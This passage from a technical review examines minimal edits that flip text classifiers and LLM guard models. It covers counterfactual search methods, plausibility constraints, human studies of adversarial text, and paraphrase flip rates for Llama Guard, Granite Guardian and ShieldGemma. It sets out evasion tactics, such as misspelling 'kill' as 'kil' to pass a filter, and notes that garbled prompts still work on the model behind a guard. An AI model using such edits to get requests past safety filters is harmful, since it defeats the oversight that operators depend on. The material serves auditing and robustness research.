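Here g is the distance from the original, under whatever measure the user chooses, and h is the shortfall in the classifier's probability for the desired label, as a fraction of the threshold. The programmer's question has a 0.426 probability of being allowed, so at a threshold of 0.5, h is (0.5 − 0.426)/0.5, or about 0.15. The weight w starts at 1, so the search first moves towards any text that flips the verdict. The weight then halves each round, which makes closeness to the original matter more in later rounds.

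This method needs scores and a collection of labelled texts, but no gradients. It first picks the closest text in the collection that already has the desired label, and returns that text if it finds nothing better. This guarantees a result with the desired label, but the result may be someone else's review rather than an edit of the original. The method doesn't guarantee the smallest edit, because h only roughly estimates the remaining distance.

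The choice of available edit steps matters as much here as the editor's training did for MiCE. With the same classifier and budget, removing the swaps to typical words increased the average edit to film plot descriptions from 27% to 46% of the text's length.

### Asking a language model for the edit

The easiest method is to ask a language model to write the edit. FIZLE, a method from 2024, is little more than a prompt. In one version the model edits the text directly, and in another it first identifies the important words and then changes as few of them as possible. FIZLE doesn't need access to the classifier, but it also gets no feedback from it, so someone has to check afterwards whether the classifier's output has changed.

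Edits written by a language model often fail to flip the classifier's verdict. McAleese and Keane (2024), in *A Comparative Analysis of Counterfactual Explanation Methods for Text Classifiers*, compared five methods on 1,000 texts from each of two datasets. On short film reviews, GPT-4-Turbo with the simple prompt flipped 88% of the verdicts, while CLOSS, which uses gradients to help replace words, flipped 96%. On a task where the classifier decides whether a sentence answers a question, GPT-4-Turbo flipped 42% and CLOSS 99%. Naming the important words first reduced GPT-4-Turbo's rate to 26%. However, its texts read more naturally than those of CLOSS on both datasets.

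One plausible reason for the gap is that any competent reader can guess which words make a review negative, but it is harder to guess what a classifier uses to match questions with answers. The cause of a mistaken block may also be hard to guess, since the classifier has reacted to something a careful reader would have passed over. GPT-4-Turbo is several generations old, and newer models may guess better, but their guesses would still have to be checked by running the classifier.

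A guard model that is itself a language model can be asked to edit a text so that its own verdict changes. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) called such self-generated counterfactuals unreliable. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) measured how the problem depends on model size. They tested ten open-weight Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Each model labelled a text, edited it as little as possible to reverse the label, then labelled the edited version. The texts were film reviews, labelled positive or negative, and pairs of sentences, labelled by whether one follows from the other.

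Larger models succeeded far more often at reversing their own labels. Averaged over three styles of prompt, the smallest Llama model did so on 4% of the film reviews and the largest on 89%. For Qwen the figures were 12% and 87%. Across both tasks, the success rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in size. Even so, the largest Qwen model failed on 5–17% of texts, depending on the task and the prompt. For the largest models, only about half of the changes fell on words that human annotators had marked as evidence for the label.

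The style of prompt affected the size of the edit. In one example, the model was given the sentence "The movie was dull, predictable, and failed to engage the audience." When told to make minimal changes, it wrote that the movie was "engaging, enjoyable, and pleasantly surprising", which changes seven of the eleven words. When it first had to list the words behind its label, it changed only three. Both edits reversed the label, so the seven-word edit was not the smallest.

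In tests by Kalyvas and colleagues, listing the words first raised the flip rate in 11 of 20 settings and lowered it in 9, compared with the plain prompt. These results are more mixed than their warning that listing the words first makes edits look better but work less often. The warning does apply to some of the models that were best at the task, since the 9 settings include both tasks for each of the three largest Qwen models.

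### Measuring the size of an edit

All of these methods need a measure of size, and the measure can decide which edit wins. Four replacements for "kill" in the programmer's question all get it past the toy filter, each with a sum of −2.3:

| Replacement | Characters changed | Words changed | What the question now asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| fill | 1 | 1 | nothing sensible |
| stop | 4 | 1 | the same |
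| start | 5 | 1 | the opposite |
| shut down | 9 | 2 | the same |

Both counts are Levenshtein distances, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into the other. The nonsensical edit is the smallest by characters, but the first three edits tie by words. "Shut down" is the largest edit by both counts, although a programmer could use it just as well as "stop".

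Embedding similarity is meant to get closer to meaning. An encoder turns each text into a list of numbers, and the cosine of the angle between the two lists measures how similar the texts are. But the score can stay high when an edit reverses a text's message. In the study by Kalyvas and colleagues, the largest models produced film reviews with a similarity of about 0.97 to 0.98 to the originals, even though most of the edits had turned praise into criticism or the reverse. After such an edit, a long review still discusses the same film in mostly the same words. For a guard model, a high similarity score is therefore weak evidence that two prompts make the same request.

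Changing the distance measure can reverse a comparison between methods. On Yelp reviews, Gilo and Markovitch found that MiCE made smaller edits than their own search by word distance (0.27 against 0.56), but larger ones by embedding distance (0.084 against 0.066). They found the same reversal on Amazon reviews. This is partly because their search optimised whichever distance they were measuring, while for MiCE they could only pick the best of ten finished candidates. The averages also include the fallback texts, so a failed search counts as a very large edit instead of being left out.

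Most studies divide the distance by the length of the text, so the result doesn't show how many words changed. A distance of 0.09 is one changed word in the programmer's question but about 21 in a 230-word review.

### Smallest edits and edits that can't be shortened

A search can end with an edit that has no unnecessary parts but is not the smallest possible. Suppose the toy filter's developer adds "shoot" to its list with a weight of +1.8, "strike" with +1.0 and "burn" with +0.9. A film crew's note reads "Shoot the last scene, strike the set and burn the footage to disc." The note's sum is 1.7 and its score is 0.85, so the filter blocks it.

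Deleting "shoot" brings the sum to −0.1, and the note passes. A search that works backwards from the end of the sentence would instead delete "burn" and then "strike", which brings the sum to −0.2. Restoring either word gets the note blocked again, so this edit can't be shortened, but it is twice as long as the smallest one. Martens and Provost call a set like this "minimal" and the smallest set "minimum-sized", so a minimal explanation in their sense may not be a minimal edit as defined earlier.

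Undoing changes one at a time is also a weaker test than theirs. For example, a classifier might label a review negative if it criticises anything. A search could turn the negative review "The plot is dull and the acting is fine" into the positive "The plot is clever and the acting is not awful". That takes three changes: replacing "dull" with "clever", replacing "fine" with "awful", and adding "not". Undoing any one of them makes the review negative again, but undoing the last two together gives "The plot is clever and the acting is fine", which is positive with only one change.

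Delta debugging, a technique from software testing, systematically tests single changes, which takes little computation. Testing every combination takes much more, since an edit with twelve changes has more than 4,000 shorter versions. Even an auditor who checked them all would learn nothing about edits that use other words.

### Why a failed search proves little

*On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (Artelt, Olsen and Tierney, 2026) collects mathematical results on whether an algorithm can always find the smallest edit quickly, and adds new ones. For yes-or-no inputs, such as whether a word is present, the problem is easy for a single linear classifier or a single decision tree. For neural networks built from ReLU units, a common and simple component, it is NP-complete. Nobody knows a method for NP-complete problems that stays fast on every case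 as the problem grows, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. The problem is also hard for several linear classifiers combined, and even for a single one if a neural network has to approve each edit as plausible.

Finding an edit that is nearly the smallest is also hard. Artelt and colleagues cite an earlier result that, unless the common belief is wrong, no fast method for ReLU networks can guarantee an edit much less than ln n times as large as the smallest, where n is the number of neurons. For a million neurons, that factor is about 14. The new theorems are about the objective of Wachter and colleagues, which combines distance and penalty. No fast method can guarantee a value within a factor of a million of the best for this objective, even for networks with one hidden layer.

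These theorems describe the worst case, so a search may still do well on most real texts, and Artelt and colleagues point out that heuristic methods often give useful explanations. The results don't directly cover transformers, the networks behind most current guard models, though there is little reason to expect transformers to be easier. The theorems rule out a general guarantee that a fast search has found the smallest edit, or one nearly as small.

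A search can find no edit because none exists, but also because its permitted steps did not include the right edit, its scores led it away from that edit, or it ran out of time. Ramon and colleagues saw the last of these when they used a third method, SHAP-C, on fraud data. With 5,000 samples per case, it explained 75% of a nonlinear model's decisions, and with 7,000 it explained up to 100% of the same model's decisions. The decisions left unexplained at 5,000 samples could easily have been mistaken for robust ones.

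Some methods can rule out a flip within a limited set of edits. The solver of Ustun and colleagues can certify that no allowed change to an input flips a linear classifier's decision, and trying all 550 one-word swaps shows whether any of them does. Outside these settings, a successful search gives an upper bound on the edit margin, because the smallest edit can't be larger than the one it found. A search that finds nothing does not show that no edit exists.

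## How plausibility constraints change the smallest edit

A search for the smallest edit can only return edits that its rules allow, and many researchers add a rule that the edited text must be plausible. They don't all mean the same thing by it. The word covers at least five requirements, and an edit can meet four of them while failing the fifth. Suppose the programmer from the earlier example wants to get rid of a frozen program. Each of these versions of the question gets past the toy filter but fails mainly one requirement:

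| Requirement | Version that fails it |
|---|---|
| Likely under real data | By what means might one halt a python process running in the background? |
| Fluent | How do I kil a python process running in the background? |
| Same meaning | How do I restart a python process running in the background? |
| Feasible for the person | As this server's administrator, how do I halt a python process running in the background? (from someone who isn't the administrator) |
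| Serves the writer's purpose | The same question in French, from someone who can't read the reply |

The first version is grammatical and clear, but hardly anyone writes that way to a chatbot. The third is a different request, although restarting would also get rid of the frozen program.

### Likely texts and possible steps

*Generating Realistic Natural Language Counterfactuals* (Robeer, Bex and Feelders, 2021) illustrates the first requirement with the sentence "I loved how the police helped me solve my case." Deleting words can reverse a classifier's prediction but leaves fragments such as "how the police helped me solve my". Replacing "loved" with "hated" also reverses it and leaves a normal sentence. The paper calls a text realistic if nobody could tell it apart from the other texts in a dataset from the same domain, so a realistic film review differs from a realistic tweet. It estimates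 realism with a discriminator, a model trained to score from 0 to 1 how likely a text is to have come from the data. Another of the paper's realistic examples changes only "police" to "men". The prediction becomes negative although the writer is as pleased as before, so a realistic edit can still expose a classifier error.

Poyiadzi, Sokol and colleagues (2019), in *FACE*, argue that the edited case must be both likely and reachable from the person's current position. They compare four points that would each reverse an applicant's refusal. Point A is the nearest and point B's score passes by a comfortable margin, but the data contain almost nobody like either. Points C and D both resemble many real cases. C is closer, but they recommend D because only D connects to the applicant through a chain of similar real cases.

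Their algorithm builds a graph by linking each case in the dataset to the cases close to it. In their experiments, the weight of a link is its length times −log p, where p is the estimated density of the data at the link's midpoint. A link through a region with density 0.5 has a weight of 0.69 per unit of length, while one through a region with density 0.01 has a weight of 4.6, so the path with the lowest total weight tends to avoid sparse regions even if this makes it longer. The user can remove impossible links, such as one that makes a person younger, and can set a minimum density and a minimum classifier confidence for the case at the end of the path. A standard shortest-path algorithm then finds the path. On artificial data, the strictest settings produced no counterfactual, looser ones produced a good one, and the loosest produced a bad one.

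Feasibility constraints can rule out nearly all the counterfactuals that a method proposes. *FACEGroup* (Fragkathoulas, 2024) measured the share of counterfactuals that had at least one feasible route. On a census dataset, one earlier method scored 85% with no constraints and 0.24% with all of them. The drop was much smaller on some other datasets, for example from 26% to 20%. The FACEGroup method always scored 100%, but on one dataset it needed 133 counterfactuals with the constraints and 15 without them.

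Constraints can also be hard, which excludes an edit, or soft, which makes it less attractive. *FCx* (Markou, Kalogeraki and Gunopulos, 2026) takes hard constraints from domain experts and infers soft ones from the data. *CounterFlowNet* (Furman, Marszałek and colleagues, 2026) never changes a feature that the person can't change, but it treats plausibility as a soft constraint. Its reward multiplies a plausibility score by factors that favor a changed verdict, a short distance and few changed features. If all the factors have full weight, each changed feature after the first multiplies the reward by about 0.37. A implausible edit to one feature can therefore earn a higher reward than an otherwise equal edit to two, unless the longer edit scores more than 2.7 times as high on plausibility.

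All of these methods except the one by Robeer and colleagues were built for tables or images. The idea of a route carries over poorly to text because a writer can replace a whole sentence at once, while an applicant may need years to raise their income. For a writer, feasibility depends mostly on what is true. An honest writer can add the four words "as this server's administrator" only if they run the server.

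### Edits that must leave something usable

A classifier often works on a list of features, while someone trying to fool it has to change the thing itself. In *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) argue, mainly with software in mind, that anyone who studies such edits should state which changes are available, what has to keep working, how a person would check that the result looks genuine, and which automatic clean-up the edit has to survive. No general procedure can decide whether two programs do the same thing, so Pierazzi and colleagues treat two programs as equivalent if both pass the same set of tests.

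Suppose x is the original's list of features and δ is a change to that list that would flip the verdict. The usable object ends up at

x + δ + η

where η stands for the side-effect features, which are whatever else had to change to meet the constraints. In general nobody can calculate η in advance, and it can move the score in either direction.

Replacing a deleted word to keep a sentence usable can raise the filter's sum. Removing "kill" from the programmer's question brings the toy filter's sum to −2.3, but the question still needs a verb. If the developer gives "stop", "halt" and "terminate" a weight of +0.1 each, adding "halt" raises the sum to −2.2, for a score of 0.10. That increase is too small to matter here, but a synonym with a weight of +2.4 would have kept the question blocked. The filter also blocks the misspelled version if the operator runs a spelling corrector that turns "kil"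 back into "kill".

Pierazzi and colleagues also found that the number of changed features is a poor measure of effort. They had to change more features to evade a hardened classifier than to evade the ordinary version, but the finished objects were about equally unremarkable. Counting changed features therefore made the hardened classifier look more robust than it was.

### Why a stricter rule can't shrink the smallest edit

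Let A be the set of edits that a loose rule allows, and let B be the part of A that a stricter rule allows. Write D(A) for the distance of the nearest edit in A that flips the verdict, and count it as infinite if there is none. Then:

1. Every flip in B is also in A.
2. So the nearest flip in A is at least as near as the nearest flip in B, and D(A) ≤ D(B).

Tightening the plausibility rule can therefore raise the minimal distance or leave it unchanged, but can't lower it. Pierazzi and colleagues similarly proved that an edit that leaves an object usable can flip the classifier's verdict only if some change to the features alone, under looser constraints, would also flip it. The reverse doesn't hold, because there may be no usable object with the required features.

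The toy filter shows both outcomes:

| Edits allowed | A nearest flip | Letters changed | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any string | kil | 1 | 1 |
| Any string that readers still understand as the same question | kil | 1 | 1 |
| Any grammatical sentence | fill | 1 | 1 |
| Only "stop", "halt" or "terminate" in place of "kill" | halt | 3 | 1 |

Of the three synonyms for "kill", "halt" is the nearest at three letter edits, compared with four for "stop" and eight for "terminate". Requiring only the same meaning, or only correct grammar, leaves the smallest edit at one letter. The synonym list requires both, which raises it to three letters. The smallest edit is one word in every case.

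### What happened when researchers enforced the rules

*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) tested whether two well-known synonym-swapping methods, TextFooler and GeneticAttack, produced text that met the standards their makers had claimed. Around that time, such methods seemed able to fool text classifiers on almost any input. People rated whether the edits preserved the meaning, on a scale where 3 means "not sure" and 4 means "agree". TextFooler's edits averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack's 2.70. A grammar checker found more errors in the altered text than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's edits and 32% of GeneticAttack's.

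Some edits plainly changed the true label. TextFooler turned "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". The classifier's output changed from positive to negative, which was arguably correct for the edited text.

The team then tightened TextFooler's rules. They used human ratings to set new minimum similarities for the swapped words and for the whole sentence, and rejected any edit that added an error the grammar checker could find. Ratings for meaning rose to about 4. These are the shares of texts on which the search still fooled a classifier built on BERT, a language model from 2018:

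| Dataset | Original rules | All strict rules | Strict, without grammar check | Strict, without word similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 85.0% | 13.9% | 15.0% | 87.1% |
| Yelp reviews | 93.2% | 5.3% | 5.8% | 74.6% |
| Rotten Tomatoes film reviews | 86.6% | 10.6% | 11.6% | 52.9% |
| SNLI sentence pairs | 94.5% | 7.2% | 9.0% | 69.8% |
| MNLI sentence pairs | 95.1% | 14.8% | 15.4% | 82.7% |

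The stricter word-similarity rule accounts for most of the fall in the success rate, since dropping the grammar check raised the rate by less than two points. Some of the remaining flips were genuine classifier errors. For example, one review advised readers to skip the film and buy the soundtrack, and changing "film" to "films" turned the classifier's verdict from negative to positive.

These figures don't show that the classifiers were robust to rewording. A similarity rule strict enough to keep out bad synonyms will also reject some good ones, and swapping single words is only one way to rephrase a sentence. Morris and colleagues left open how BERT would perform on full paraphrases that keep the meaning. *Elephant in the Room* (2020) supports their main finding. It found that most methods fooled their target classifiers but often produced unnatural text or failed to preserve the original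 label.

One of their results seems to contradict the inequality. On the Rotten Tomatoes reviews, the average share of changed words fell from 18.9% to 11.1% under the stricter rules, probably because the average covers only successful edits. Under the strict rules, the search succeeded on about one review in ten, presumably those that a small edit could flip. To compare two sets of rules fairly, a study has to use the same texts for both and count the failures.

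Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, ran a much larger test, in which 378 adults read reviews of at most 50 words. Some were originals, and others had been altered by nine word-swapping methods. Every altered review had fooled a classifier. Participants gave 28% of the altered reviews a different label from the original's. They also disagreed with the dataset's label for 11% of the unaltered reviews, so the alterations account for roughly 17 of those 28 percentage points. Participants suspected that a computer had altered 60% of the altered reviews and 21% of the originals.

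The nine methods differed widely, and those that produced fluent text did not always preserve its meaning. BAE and CLARE, for example, use a language model to propose words that fit the context. Participants found their texts less suspicious than those from most other methods, but gave only 55% of them the original label, barely better than guessing between positive and negative.

The number of changed words had no measurable effect on whether participants kept the original label, though longer edits looked more suspicious. A small edit is therefore no evidence that the meaning stayed the same. The study covered only sentiment in short English reviews, where a single adjective can decide the label. The number of changed words may matter more in longer texts or other tasks.

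### How each measure goes wrong

Few audits can afford hundreds of human readers, so most studies rely on automatic measures. For fluency, the usual choice is perplexity, which depends on the probability that a language model gives each word after reading the words before it:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) · Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁))

If each word in a four-word text has a probability of 0.1, the perplexity is 10. If one word has a probability of 0.001 instead, the perplexity rises to 32. In a 40-word text, the same word raises it only to 11. Perplexity therefore rises for a rare but correct technical term, and may barely change when a long message contains one absurd word.

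*Natural Language Counterfactual Explanations in Financial Text Classification* (Dobiczek, Altmeyer and Liem, 2025) compares perplexity with human ratings. The sentences came from the US central bank's speeches, minutes and press conferences, and a classifier labels each one as favouring tighter policy, looser policy or neither. Three methods rewrote the sentences to change the label. Lay readers rated rewrites of 100 sentences on a scale from 1 to 5, and central-bank staff rated rewrites of five sentences.

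| Method | Perplexity (lower should be better) | Fluency, lay readers | Fluency, experts | Plausibility, experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPLM | 37 | 2.86 | 2.26 | 1.83 |
| Polyjuice | 91 | 3.40 | 3.45 | 2.45 |
| RELITC | 101 | 3.43 | 3.90 | 2.12 |

Perplexity ranked the methods in exactly the opposite order to the readers. The perplexity scores came from a larger version of GPT-2, the model PPLM writes with. This may have favoured PPLM, but two other scoring models gave the same ranking. PPLM also stops at a fixed length, often in the middle of a sentence. Readers notice the missing ending, but it doesn't affect perplexity, which is calculated only from the words that are there.

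The experts' ratings of fluency and plausibility also differed. RELITC wrote the most fluent sentences, but it misused specialist terms, and the experts found Polyjuice's rewrites more plausible. One RELITC rewrite ended with the claim that "the impact of the response is still robust", which an expert said was not clear at all. The experts' ranking is tentative because it is based on only five sentences, but no method averaged even 2.5 out of 5 for plausibility. None of the automatic measures correlated significantly with plausibility. Edit distance did correlate with fluency, with smaller edits tending to read better.

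To check that an edit preserves meaning, many studies require its embedding similarity to the original to be above a cut-off. Morris (2020), in *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples*, points out that edits can fool the similarity model too. In one example, changing "Two men are sitting down" to "Two women are standing down" gave a similarity of 0.93. Earlier work used cut-offs of 0.5 to 0.8, so those studies would have accepted the edit and counted the classifier's correct change of verdict as an error.

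Raising the cut-off doesn't fully solve the problem. In another of Morris's examples, replacing "disgust" with "horror" and "however" with "still" roughly preserved the sense of a review and scored 0.96. Replacing "please", "love" and "young" with their opposites in the same review scored 0.92. A cut-off of 0.98 would reject both edits. In a longer text, both would score higher, because a few changed words affect the total less. When Morris tested the encoder on pairs of sentences that shared most of their words, it ranked a true paraphrase above a false one only 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. He still found more than twice as many edits that fooled the classifiers as edits that fooled the similarity models, so most of the flips in such studies were probably real classifier errors.

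A newer option is to ask a language model to judge the text, but the result depends heavily on the instructions. In *LBA* (2026), which tests word-swapping methods, GPT-4o rated only 28–38% of the altered film reviews as fluent, depending on the method, and 10–14% of news texts altered by three older methods. *SilentStriker* (2025), which tests a way of corrupting a language model's stored weights, instructed the judge to be "as generous as possible" when rating naturalness. Under its scoring rules, a meaningless sentence with recognisable words can get 60 to 80 points out of 100. A naturalness score means little unless the study publishes the judge's instructions and the scores of unaltered texts.

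Human judgement also depends on the question. Morris and colleagues recommend asking people whether a change preserves the meaning, not how "similar" the two texts are, because two sentences that differ by one word look similar even if they say opposite things. A grammar checker cannot replace a person either. In the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues, participants said the alterations had added grammatical errors to 41% of the texts, while a checker found errors in only 18%. The readers' background also matters, since people with professional proficiency in English recognised altered texts more often than native speakers or people with limited proficiency.

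### Editors that write fluently

The early methods often had to sacrifice fluency to get a flip, but language models have made that less necessary. Dobiczek and colleagues also gave GPT-4o examples from the original and target classes and asked it to change each sentence as little as possible, with at most five changes. It flipped the classifier's verdict on 88% of 25 sentences, against 80% for RELITC, the best of the other three methods. But its edits were more than twice as large on average, with an edit distance of 0.29 against RELITC's 0.13. The researchers thought GPT-4o's sentences seemed the best, but they didn't have readers rate them.

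The inequality is only part of the explanation for the larger edits. GPT-4o had no access to the classifier's output, so it may have changed words that didn't affect the classification. A search that combined a fluent editor with feedback from the classifier might find shorter edits that read just as well.

*Q-FAKER* (2025) had four people judge texts that a language model had edited to fool classifiers, including ones for toxic content. It reports that the edits preserved the meaning and looked more natural. Four raters is a very small sample, and Dyrmishi and colleagues found that smaller human studies had been too optimistic. Still, current language models can probably write natural sentences. As fluent text becomes easier to produce, a fluency rule excludes fewer edits, so an audit depends more on checking whether the edits preserve meaning.

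### Who has to accept the edited text

Strict plausibility rules can understate the risk, because someone determined to get past a classifier doesn't have to sound natural. Morris and colleagues give the example of people who share illegal copies of documents. The readers know that someone has altered the file and don't mind, as long as they can still read it.

Dyrmishi and colleagues take the opposite view for fake news, phishing and hate speech. Such texts also have to work on human readers, so a phishing email in garbled English fails even if it passes the filter. But they make an exception for systems that don't involve or affect people. Much of what a guard model screens is close to that exception, since a prompt usually goes next to a language model, which can process misspelled and ungrammatical text. An audit that discards every clumsy edit to a prompt would miss flips that a determined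 writer could use.

A grammar rule alone seems to rule out few successful attacks, since dropping it raised success rates by less than two points in Morris and colleagues' experiments. That result applies mainly to synonym swaps, which rarely produce misspellings or broken sentences anyway. The choice of rule matters much more when a search can change single letters, as it does for the toy filter.

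Plausibility rules that are too loose count strings that nobody would send. This matters most for false alarms, where an edit gets a harmless text blocked. Hardly anyone tries to get blocked, so a false alarm on a strange string affects almost no one, but one on an ordinary phrasing may affect thousands of users. The edited text should therefore look like real traffic. The same applies to relief, where the edit unblocks a harmless question, if the aim is to give users advice they would want to follow.

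A plausibility rule for evasion can drop fluency and likelihood, but it must still require that the edited text serve the writer's purpose. An edited prompt must still convey the request to the model behind the filter, and an edited public post must still convey its meaning to human readers. This rule would exclude many of the flips in the early studies because the edits changed what the text said, but it would keep flips where the text was only badly written.

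The toy filter therefore has two correct edit margins for the programmer's question. The margin is one letter for someone trying to get past the filter, because a chatbot would almost certainly understand "kil". It is three letters for a programmer who wants a proper sentence and is choosing among the three synonyms, the nearest of which is "halt".

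## How often rewording and translation flip guard models

Researchers can reword many texts in ordinary ways and count how often a guard model's verdict changes, rather than search for one edit that flips it. The two most detailed studies seem to disagree. One found that paraphrasing flipped between 36% and 75% of the most confident "unsafe" verdicts, depending on the guard model. The other found that rewording a request in English barely affected most guard models, although translating it affected some of them more. Much of the disagreement comes from how they count flips.

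### Paraphrased replies

Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, tested a smaller and a larger version of each of three open-weight guard models: Llama Guard 3, Granite Guardian 3.1 and ShieldGemma. Each model scores a chatbot's reply from 0 to 1. Unlike in the toy filter, a high score means safe, and a reply below 0.5 counts as unsafe. In one example, "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" scored 0.98, while "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" scored 0.41. Both replies are refusals, so the "unsafe" verdict on the second is a false positive.

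The replies came from Qwen 1.5 4B, a small language model, which responded to prompts from a hate-speech dataset called ToxiGen. The same model then wrote a set of paraphrases for each reply and discarded those that it judged to have a different meaning. A reply counts as flipped if at least one of its paraphrases gets a different verdict from the original. These are the shares of flipped replies, grouped by the original's score:

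| Guard model | Confidently unsafe (0 to 0.25) | Ambiguous | Confidently safe (0.75 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 50.0% | 83.3% | 0.25% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 75.0% | 76.9% | 0.80% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 60.0% | 23.6% | 0.06% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 35.7% | 48.6% | 0.77% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 38.9% | 50.0% | 0.58% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 53.1% | 51.4% | 0.49% |

The percentages for unsafe verdicts probably rest on very few replies. Pinneri and Louizos don't print the size of each group, but the percentages imply a minimum. When they split the replies at a score of 0.5 instead of into three groups, 59.09% of those that Llama Guard 3 8B scored below 0.5 have a flip. The smallest group that produces this figure has 22 replies, 13 of them with a flip. The 0.06% for Granite Guardian 8B requires a group of more than 1,500. If the Llama Guard group has only 22 replies,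 the 95% confidence interval runs from about 39% to 77%, which is too wide to rank the six models.

The real groups may be larger than these minimums. If 22 of about 1,600 replies scored below 0.5, the 8B Llama Guard flipped on 13 of them and, at its 0.54% rate for the rest, on about 9 others. That would be a little over 1% of all replies. The paper's average flip rate for this model is much higher, at 44.5%, because it gives the three groups equal weight whatever their size.

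The high flip rate for unsafe verdicts may also partly reflect mistakes in the original verdicts. Low scores were rare in this collection, so some replies probably received one because of an odd choice of words. Rewording such a reply tends to raise its score, and the flip then corrects a false positive. Pinneri and Louizos don't report true labels for these replies, so their flip rates don't separate corrected false positives from harmful replies that evade detection.

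Other flips may come from bad paraphrases, since one small model both wrote and filtered them. The researchers tested the filter on sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity from 0 to 5, and counted pairs rated 4 or higher as equivalent. Only 64% of the pairs the filter accepted were equivalent by this standard. The paper also cites a precision of over 90%, but that requires either a looser standard or a cut-off so strict that the filter rejects more than nine in ten true paraphrases.

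The filter may do better on Qwen's own paraphrases, because most of them are probably sound, while only about a quarter of the test pairs were equivalent. But a model that writes a bad paraphrase may well miss the error when it checks its own work. In one published example, changing "Don't let anyone in" to "Prevent any unauthorized access" raises Llama Guard's score from 0.21 to 0.90. The original excludes everyone, while the paraphrase excludes only people without permission, so both verdicts could be right.

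Pinneri and Louizos also wrote sets of 15 to 18 refusals and agreements by hand, which avoids this problem. Llama Guard 3 8B gave each refusal an average score of at least 0.96. But after some user prompts, it got "Hmm, let's talk about something else!" completely wrong, with a score that differed from a standard refusal's by 0.99, nearly the whole scale.

### Training for consistency

The same researchers trained the six models to score all versions of a reply alike, without any human labels. For each set of paraphrases, they calculate a target score p̂ and adjust the model to reduce

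(1/n) · Σ |pᵢ − p̂|

where pᵢ is the score of paraphrase i and n is the number of paraphrases.

The choice of training target can change which label the model learns. Suppose five versions of a reply score 0.30, 0.32, 0.36, 0.90 and 0.95. Their mean is 0.57, so training towards it teaches the model to call all five safe. The researchers' rule instead converts the scores to log-odds and checks whether they are lopsided. If a few versions score much higher than the rest, as here, the target is the 25th percentile, 0.32, and the model learns to call all five unsafe. If a few score much lower, the target is the 75th percentile, and for a balanced set it is the 40th.

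Training towards the mean often produced the lowest flip rates, but it did so by pushing scores upwards, towards "safe", and a model that calls everything safe never flips. Some models no longer gave any confident "unsafe" verdicts, and accuracy fell on BeaverTails, which has human safety labels. The researchers' own rule cut the average flip rate across the six models from 36% to 15%. Accuracy rose by 1.6 percentage points on average, with the largest gain for the smaller Llama Guard (from 68.7% to 72.0%) and a slight loss for the smaller Granite Guardian.

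These averages again give small and large groups equal weight, and training also moves replies between groups, so the averages can be misleading. For example, temperature scaling divides the log-odds of every score by a constant. This can make a model less confident but can't move a score across 0.5, so every verdict and every flip stays the same. Yet in the paper's results, the average flip rate of ShieldGemma 9B fell from 29.8% to 1.1% after temperature scaling, purely because replies changed groups.

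Dividing the replies at 0.5 avoids this problem and makes consistency training look less successful:

| Guard model | Originals scored unsafe, before → after training | Originals scored safe, before → after training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 59.1% → 50.0% | 0.5% → 1.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 79.5% → 36.8% | 1.3% → 2.9% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 79.7% → 65.4% | 1.5% → 2.3% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 67.4% → 46.8% | 4.3% → 3.6% |
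| ShieldGemma 9B | 59.4% → 35.7% | 1.1% → 1.8% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 63.6% → 33.8% | 0.8% → 3.6% |

After training, flips became rarer among replies that the models scored unsafe, but in five of the six models they became more common among replies scored safe. The improvement among unsafe-scored replies may be partly an effect of group size. For the smaller Llama Guard, the smallest counts consistent with the rates in the unsafe column are 31 flips among 39 replies before training and 32 among 87 after it. If those are the real counts, the number of flips barely changed, and the rate fell by more than half because the model scored more than twice as many replies unsafe. Most replies are scored safe by a wide margin, so for several models the share of all replies that flipped may have risen.

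To find out whether the models had learned more than Qwen's habits of phrasing, Pinneri and Louizos also tested them on Shakespearean, legalistic, overdramatic and pirate-style versions of the replies. Flip rates for confidently unsafe replies fell in all six models, for example from 58% to 37% in the larger Llama Guard. However, 4 of the 18 rates rose. Three of those were for confidently safe replies:

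- Llama Guard 3 8B: from 6.5% to 10.0%
- Llama Guard 3 1B: from 13.3% to 17.0%
- Granite Guardian 3.1 8B: from 18.9% to 26.9%

The fourth was for Granite Guardian 8B's ambiguous replies, where the rate rose from 69% to 72%.

A more basic limit of consistency training is that it teaches a model to ignore differences in wording, but not which differences matter. To learn that, the model would need training on pairs of similar texts with different true labels.

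### Verdicts that change without any edit

A guard model may give a different verdict when run again on the same text. How often this happens is called its noise floor, and a flip rate is hard to interpret without it. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) had eleven language models judge which of two replies was safer, then repeated the test. Up to 5.7% of a model's votes changed, even at temperature 0, the setting at which a model always chooses its most probable output. One cause is that servers process requests in batches, and the batch can affect which low-level code does the calculation. The resulting differences are tiny, so they change a vote only when the model scores the two options almost equally.

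*Same Attack, Different Judge* (2026) found that newer language models also changed 4.0% to 8.6% of their verdicts on whether requests were harmful when the same requests were repeated unchanged. If a judge changes 8% of its verdicts on unchanged repeats, an attack that appears to flip 5% is not evidence that the attack worked.

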